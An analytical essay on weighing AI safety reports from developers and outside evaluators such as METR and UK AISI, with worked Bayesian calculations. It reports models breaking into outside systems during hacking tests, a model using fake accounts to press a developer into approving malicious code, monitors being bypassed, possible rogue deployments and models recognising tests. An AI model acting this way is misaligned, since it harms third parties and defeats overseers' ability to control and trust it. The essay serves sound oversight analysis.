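METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have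 made it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. METR expected their ability to do so to increase substantially within months.

METR's statement doesn't contradict what Anthropic was saying about Opus 4.6 at the time. A small rogue deployment that staff can shut down is far less serious than a catastrophe, so the risk of catastrophe could still have been very low. But someone who had read only Anthropic's statement would have been surprised by METR's.

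Some of METR's evidence came from a researcher who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents. METR (2026) told its supporters in June that the researcher had got past the monitors with modest effort, but that this would have been very hard for the models of the time. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research later found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring as well. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

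### The incident Anthropic had missed

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' actions.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic search for incidents missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material to share with METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. The search found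 the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Having to prepare material for METR led Anthropic to notice that its search was incomplete, before METR had discovered anything. A count of the problems that evaluators find will omit cases like this and so underestimate the value of outside review. Only Anthropic has described what happened, but it had little reason to invent a story in which its own search failed. Its statement that there were no further serious incidents deserves more caution, because Anthropic was using its own model to look for misconduct by its own models.

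The January incident also weakens an argument METR made in March, when it said it was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. By then an early version of the model had already broken into a real system, and Anthropic would not find out for another five months. METR's statement was accurate, because the break-in happened during a test, not public use. But a lack of known incidents is weak evidence if nobody has searched the records thoroughly.

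Anthropic has explained the incidents in different ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's complaint about a letter to Congress, later walked back, in which the company called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, blamed poor security and two faults in the company's models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The misconfiguration that let the models reach the internet doesn't explain what they did there.

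### What British government testers found

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own tests of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

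Nine in 43, or about one in five, is evidence of what the model would do with few barriers, not of how often it would misbehave for ordinary customers. The test invited the model to hack, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on models for general release.

The institute's testing also created the danger it revealed, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then its normal practice but no longer is. The hacking tests behind Anthropic's four incidents also came from an outside evaluation partner. Outside evaluators can add to the risk from a model, so their own security deserves scrutiny too.

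Anthropic and the institute published separate analyses in October. According to XenoSpectrum, they agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training, or from the newer models realising they were in a test, in which case it might not carry over to ordinary use.

### OpenAI's o3 and the FrontierMath scores

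The best-known dispute over a benchmark score concerns OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems assembled by the research group Epoch AI. Earlier models had solved about 2%. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got a score of about 10%.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better software around the model, or given it more computing power for each problem, than Epoch AI did. OpenAI also used a version of the collection with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used one with 290.

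The change in problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger collection included all 180 and o3 solved none of the others, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or about 16%. The rest must come from something else, such as computing power or the model itself.

The released version of o3 differed from the one tested in December. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on a different benchmark, said the released version was a different model, and an OpenAI employee said the company had tuned it for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score, close to the one Epoch AI later found.

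Both scores could therefore be correct, and nobody has shown that OpenAI invented its figure. But the result OpenAI announced came from a version and a setup that customers couldn't buy, so Epoch AI's 10% was more useful to someone deciding whether to use o3 in 2025. The 25% was more relevant to anyone worried about what OpenAI could do with its best model and plenty of computing power, though no outsider had reproduced it.

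Epoch AI wasn't entirely independent. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems, and Epoch AI was slow to disclose this. These ties make the low score Epoch AI reported for OpenAI's model more believable, because an evaluator influenced by its sponsor would have been more likely to report a high one.

### Sorting the disagreements

Some of these cases belong in more than one row of the table, because METR could correct a fact and also reject the argument Anthropic based on it.

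| How the outsider and the developer differed | Cases |
|---|---|
| They had different facts | Training pressure on Opus 4; the missing survey answer; weaknesses in monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI; the incident found by British testers; most of the FrontierMath gap |
| They read the same facts differently | Whether AI had sped up research by "less than two" or "roughly two"; whether Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold; why newer models behaved better in the British tests |
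| They agreed, but the outsider had other or better grounds | Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6; automated research by Opus 4.6; misalignment risk in August 2026 |

The fourth break-in doesn't fit any of the rows, since Anthropic corrected itself before METR had formed a view.

The corrections mostly concerned how well a company had tested or monitored its models, and none overturned a conclusion about catastrophic risk. This makes sense, since an outsider can show that a test was poor much more easily than that a catastrophe is likely.

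Outside review led to four of Anthropic's mistakes being corrected or disclosed. Three of them, the answer about training pressure, the survey count and the incomplete search, made its models look safer than the evidence justified. The fourth, the faulty experiment on hidden tasks, made Opus 4.6 look more dangerous. If mistakes were equally likely to go either way, at least three out of four would still favour the company 31% of the time, so these cases can't show that developers' mistakes tend to favour the developer.

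### Missing cases and unknown risks

Nearly all of these cases involve Anthropic, largely because it let METR review its risk reports and published a good deal about its own failures. A developer that allowed no reviews would have no published disagreements, so ranking companies by the number of problems outsiders had reported would penalise companies for allowing review.

Some disagreements probably never became public. Anthropic could have vetoed at least two of METR's reviews, in May and October 2026. Any of the four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* could have withdrawn without METR saying so. METR also let companies remove non-public details, and mentioned the removals only when it thought the details were highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main findings, and it tried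 not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR disclosed all this and explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

Even a few missing reports could make disagreement look much rarer than it is. If evaluators seriously disagreed with developers in four reviews out of ten, and developers blocked two of those four, the public would see eight reviews, two of them critical, and would estimate the rate of disagreement at 25% instead of 40%.

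Conflicts of interest could also have softened what METR did publish. According to Bot Mutiny, METR noted in November that its willingness to criticise redactions might affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict checked this person's work, which would help catch biased analysis but not reveal questions the person had chosen not to ask.

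The hardest problem is that nobody knows the true level of risk. METR and Anthropic agreed five times that it was low, but the absence of a catastrophe since then is weak evidence that they were right. Their agreement also means less than it would if they had investigated separately, because METR got much of its evidence from Anthropic and the two share many assumptions about how to look for danger. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

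## How much weight to give each report: a worked calculation

Readers can work out roughly how far to trust a report without knowing the true level of risk. They need only a starting estimate of the risk, the probability *d* that the assessor would find a serious problem, and the probability *r* that the assessor would disclose it.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a serious problem, and assume for now that assessors never raise false alarms. If developers find 80% of the serious problems in their models and disclose 30% of those they find, they will report problems in 24 of the 100 bad models. The other 76 will get clean reports, along with all 900 safe models. Of these 976 models, 76 (7.8%) have a serious problem, so a developer's clean report lowers the chance of a serious problem from 10% to 7.8%.

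In general, an assessor reports a real problem with probability *d* × *r*, so a bad model gets a clean report with probability 1 − *dr*. A safe model always gets one. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a clean report is if the model is safe than if it is not:

likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − *dr*).

To use it, a reader divides the odds of a problem by the ratio. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The developer's ratio is 1 / 0.76, or about 1.3, and dividing by it gives odds of 0.76 to 9, which is 7.8% again. If *p* is the chance of a problem before the report, the chance after a clean one is

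*p*(1 − *dr*) / (1 − *p* × *dr*).

The table applies this to three kinds of assessor, starting each time from a 10% chance. The values of *d* and *r* are illustrative.

| Who issued the clean report | *d* | *r* | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a serious problem afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 7.8% |
| Outsider with limited access | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 6.6% |
| Embedded evaluator | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 4.7% |
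| Developer and limited outsider, with independent errors | – | – | 2.1 | 5.1% |

These values are based on the assumption that developers find more than outsiders but disclose less. The embedded evaluator works inside the company and accepts some redactions, so its *r* is a little lower than the limited outsider's.

Honest reporting can't make up for poor detection. If the limited outsider reported everything it found, its clean report would still leave a 6.3% chance of a problem. A clean report from a developer that reported everything it found would leave a 2.2% chance, the lowest in the example. If the outsider's presence made the developer more candid, raising its *r* from 0.3 to 0.5, clean reports from both would leave a 4.1% chance instead of 5.1%.

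Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. If an embedded evaluator matched the developer's 0.8 and its own *r* stayed the same, the remaining chance would be 3.8%.

### When assessors make the same mistakes

The 5.1% for two clean reports relies on multiplying 0.76 by 0.64. Multiplying them is correct only if the outsider is no more likely to miss a problem that the developer missed or hid than to miss any other problem. That is doubtful when the outsider reads the developer's evidence instead of running tests, as Jurkovic and colleagues did in October.

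Suppose a reviewer can notice only problems that the developer has already found. If the evidence reaches the reviewer, it notices half of these problems and reports 90% of those it notices. Its value then depends on whether the developer hands over the findings it didn't publish:

| What the outsider works from | Chance of a serious problem after two clean reports |
|---|---|
| Its own tests, with independent errors | 5.1% |
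| All of the developer's findings | 5.3% |
| The published findings and half of the unpublished ones | 6.6% |
| The published findings only | 7.8% |

In this example, a reviewer who sees everything is nearly as useful as a tester, because the developer hides more problems than it misses. A reviewer who sees only what the public sees adds nothing. If the developer found only 40% of problems but disclosed 60% of those, its own clean report would be worth the same as before, but adding a reviewer who saw everything would only reduce the chance of a problem to 7.1%. Reading a developer's files is a good way to check whether it disclosed the problems it found, but a poor way to find problems its tests missed. The calculation slightly understates reviewers' value, because they sometimes notice something the developer overlooked, as METR did when it asked about training pressure on Claude Opus 4.

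Outsiders who run their own tests can also repeat their own mistakes. If each report's errors were independent, five clean reports on the same model from the limited outsider would lower the chance of a problem from 10% to 1.2%. But the outsider's methods might always miss half of all serious problems and catch each of the others 80% of the time. One clean report would then be worth as much as before, but five would leave a 5.3% chance of a problem, and further reports would barely change it.

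METR's five agreements with Anthropic therefore don't count as five separate pieces of evidence, even setting aside that they covered different models. They also deserve different weights. METR based its May agreement partly on its own tests, so its mistakes were less likely to coincide with Anthropic's than in October.

### What the Gujarat reform was worth

The Gujarat experiment allows the same calculation with measured error rates. When plants chose and paid their auditors, the auditors reported about 65% of violations as "compliant". If they also reported every legal reading as "compliant", the likelihood ratio of a "compliant" report was 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5.

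Under the new system, a violation had only a 14% chance of passing, which gives a ratio of about 7.1.

Under the old system, a "compliant" report lowered the chance that a reading broke the limit from 44% to 34%. With a ratio of 7.1, the chance would have fallen to 10%. For soot and dust, the old reports were almost worthless because auditors passed nearly every reading. A "compliant" report lowered the chance of a violation only from 59% to 56%.

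The ratio of 7.1 is probably too high, because the figures from Duflo and colleagues are net differences, in which mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. For air pollutants, the share of readings that auditors reported as legal under the new system was about 3 percentage points lower than the share the colleges found. That could be chance, or emissions could have changed between the visits, but it may also mean that auditors reported some legal readings as violations. For water pollutants alone, the ratios are about 1.7 under the old system and 4.2 under the new one. If auditors had wrongly reported 5% of all legal readings as violations, the overall ratios would be 1.3 and 4.3.

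On any of these assumptions, the reform as a whole made a favourable report far more informative.

AI evaluators would struggle to match that ratio of 4, which requires *dr* to be at least 0.75. The embedded evaluator in the example could not reach 0.75 even if it reported everything it found. AI evaluators have no test for deception as dependable as a laboratory analysis of waste water.

### Why bad news deserves more weight

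A developer's report that its model has a problem deserves more belief than a report that it doesn't, and how much more depends on how often the developer raises false alarms. If an assessor wrongly reports a problem in a fraction *f* of safe models, it is *dr* / *f* times as likely to report a problem when the model has one as when it doesn't.

An outsider might raise a false alarm about 5% of safe models, because it misunderstands a system or sets its threshold too low. A developer might do so for 0.5%, since it can check with the people who built the model and loses money if it raises a false alarm. If the chance of a problem starts at 10%, a bad report from the limited outsider raises it to 44%. A bad report from the developer raises it to 84%, although a clean one lowered it by only about two points.

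Mowshowitz lists several admissions from Anthropic's August risk report, including that the company had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had given unmonitored agents access to sensitive resources. A reader can accept both almost at face value. The report's reassurances deserve the usual, much smaller weight, and perhaps slightly less, because an admission that monitoring failed also suggests a lower *d* for everything the monitors were supposed to catch.

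Admissions about capabilities are an exception. A developer that calls its model dangerously good at hacking is also advertising a powerful product, so it has some reason to exaggerate. It gains no such advantage from admitting that its monitors were off.

A clean report is worth even less if the developer chooses which reports to publish. Suppose three limited outsiders examine a model independently and the developer publishes just one clean report if it gets any. That report lowers the chance of a problem only from 10% to 9.6%. If the developer published all three reports and all were clean, the chance would be 2.8%.

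Redactions can have a similar effect. If a developer made half of the limited outsider's critical reports look clean by removing the crucial passage, a clean report from that outsider would leave an 8.4% chance of a problem instead of 6.6%. An evaluator can prevent this by saying what it had to leave out, as METR did in November.

A veto works differently because it prevents a report from appearing at all. If a developer blocks half of the critical reports, and 5% of evaluations produce no report for innocent reasons, then silence after an evaluation raises the chance of a problem from 10% to about 33%. But readers can infer this only if they know the evaluation took place. METR's four-company pilot allowed companies to exit silently, which would have hidden this evidence. Apollo Research has secured what it calls "meta-transparency" rights from OpenAI, which let it explain the conditions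 and limits of its work in public. A developer with nothing to hide loses very little by granting such rights.

### Which source should lead on which claim

A safety report usually makes several claims, and the same assessor may deserve a lot of weight on one and little on another. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Readers can likewise estimate *d* and *r* separately for each claim.

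Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) names four claims that developers should be able to make, which match the four questions Apollo is now investigating at OpenAI. A reader needs training records to judge whether training encouraged a model to subvert its controls, and logs to judge whether the model tried to do so inside the company. An excellent test of the finished model would settle neither. For the five main types of claim, these sources seem best placed to lead:

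| Type of claim | Source that should lead | Main weakness of a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Outside specialists testing a version without safeguards | Too little time or skill to bring out what the model can do |
| Model behaviour | Embedded evaluator | The model may recognise tests |
| Safeguards against misuse | Outside attackers, including government testers | The attackers may not have tried hard enough |
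| Training facts | Developer, with outsiders checking its records | Few outsiders can see the records |
| Company practice | Embedded evaluator | Nobody may have logged the incident |

Several outsiders can run the same capability test, and specialists in fields such as pathogens may know more than the developer's staff. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that independence also matters in choosing which risks to look for. But outsiders' advantage over the developer depends on their time with the model and their access to it. Some evaluators have had less than a week with a model before release, and others more than twenty working days. If the evaluator had a few days with the public version, the developer's own tests are probably better evidence of what the model can't do.

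A clean result from a behavioural test of a finished model deserves little weight, whoever ran the test, because the model may have recognised it. The best source on behaviour is an embedded evaluator that can also examine the model's ordinary work. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internals too, partly to detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. Where no evaluator has such access, a reader should treat the question of how the model behaves as mostly open, however many clean results the developer publishes.

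AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes testing safeguards against misuse as part of the institute's work, alongside testing capabilities. One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, whoever carried it out. A report that no attack succeeded means much more if skilled attackers tried for two months rather than two days, and it deserves little weight if it doesn't state how much effort they made. Developers know their safeguards' weak points, but the staff who built a filter are the least likely to think of a way round it.

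The developer has to be the main source only for facts about training, because it has the records, but its denials are weak evidence on their own. Apollo Research wants third parties to carry out "training-run assessments", which would examine intermediate versions of the model, its rewards and training data, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo intends to offer these assessments, so it would gain from demand for them, but without them readers have only the developer's word. If an outsider has seen the records and confirms a denial, readers should give the denial roughly twice as much weight, and perhaps more if the outsider chose which records to see.

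An embedded evaluator can compare a company's written policy with what staff do. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with at least three areas: the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the alignment of the models. They want detailed public reports at least once a quarter. That frequency makes sense because these facts change quickly, and a clean report on permissions in January is weak evidence about permissions in June. The developer's own incident reports still matter a great deal, because even an embedded team will see only part of a company.

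### The probabilities are guesses

Nobody has measured *d* or *r* for an AI developer or evaluator, so the calculation may give a false impression of precision. If the developer's *r* were 0.1, the chance of a problem after a clean report would be 9.3%. If it were 0.6, the chance would be 5.5%. Raising the limited outsider's *d* from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers its result from 8.4% to 4.9%. Because these ranges overlap, the example can't prove that an outsider's report is worth more than a developer's.

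The calculation can show what someone would have to believe to rank one report above another. The limited outsider's *dr* is 0.36, and a developer with a *d* of 0.8 matches that if it discloses 45% of the serious problems it finds. Anyone who trusts developers more than outsiders with limited access should therefore expect developers to disclose more than 45% of such problems, or have a lower opinion of the outsiders. The calculation can also help people who disagree about a system card find out whether they disagree about the company's honesty or the tests.

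For any plausible values of *d* and *r*, a single clean report also doesn't justify near certainty that there is no serious problem. For one such report to lower the chance of a serious problem from 10% to 1%, *dr* would have to be about 0.91, so *d* and *r* would each have to be at least that high. No AI evaluator has shown that it can find nine serious problems in ten.

A government that lets a company release a model after a clean report has implicitly judged both probabilities, even if it refuses to estimate them. Planted flaws and the fuller evidence that Cotra wants evaluators to publish would make better estimates possible.

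### False comfort

A more serious worry is that outside review will make people feel safer than they should. Gyges thinks METR is so poorly placed to check Anthropic that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

Suppose a government requires extra safeguards whenever it puts the chance of a serious problem above 5%. After a clean report from a limited outside evaluation, the calculated chance is 6.6%, so the safeguards should stay. If officials treat the word "independent" as near-proof of safety and put the chance at 2%, they will drop safeguards that they would have kept without the report.

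A company that expects METR to catch its mistakes may also look less carefully for them and therefore fix fewer. If this raised the chance of a serious problem from 10% to about 15%, it would cancel the whole benefit of the limited outsider's clean report.

But neither danger makes the outsider's findings worthless. They would be worthless only if METR's *dr* were close to zero, and METR's published criticisms of Anthropic rule this out. The better remedy for false comfort is for evaluators to state prominently what they could have missed. AISI has acknowledged that evaluations can't provide confident assurance that a particular system is safe. It would help if evaluators repeated this next to every favourable conclusion and gave the specific reasons. Companies that advertise an evaluator's approval should have to state these limits too.

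### Is a few percentage points worth the cost?

In the example, adding the limited outsider's report to the developer's lowers the estimated chance of a problem from 7.8% to 5.1%. The value of a report depends on whether it could change a decision, so even a small change like this can be worth months of expert work if it leads to a different decision.

Suppose releasing a model with a serious problem would cause $1 billion of damage, and a delay would let the developer find and fix the problem. After the developer's clean report, the expected damage from a release is $78 million (7.8% of $1 billion). The table shows the expected value of the outsider's report at that point, before its findings are known, assuming independent errors and no false alarms.

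| Cost of delay | Best decision without the outsider | Best decision if the outsider's report is clean | Value of commissioning the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Delay | Delay | Nothing |
| $60 million | Delay | Release | About $8 million |
| $100 million | Release | Release | About $25 million |

When a delay costs $20 million, the developer should delay whatever the outsider finds, so the report has no value for this decision. At $60 million, a clean report makes it reasonable to avoid the delay. The evaluation is worth the most at $100 million. A clean report would not change the decision, but there is a 2.8% chance that the outsider will report a problem that the developer's report left out, and stopping the release would then save $900 million.

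An evaluation costing about $5 million, the sum METR sought for each of its main lines of work, could pay for itself in either of the last two cases. It would not if the outsider saw only the developer's published findings, because the outsider's report could never differ from the developer's.

If a serious problem could cause catastrophic damage, say $1 trillion, a $100 million delay is worth it unless the probability of a problem is below 0.01%. No clean report in the example brings the probability close to that level, so a company can't justify such a release by pointing to favourable evaluations. Developers release models without that much assurance anyway. Outside evaluation of catastrophic risks is therefore valuable mainly when it finds a problem, and only if someone would then stop the release.
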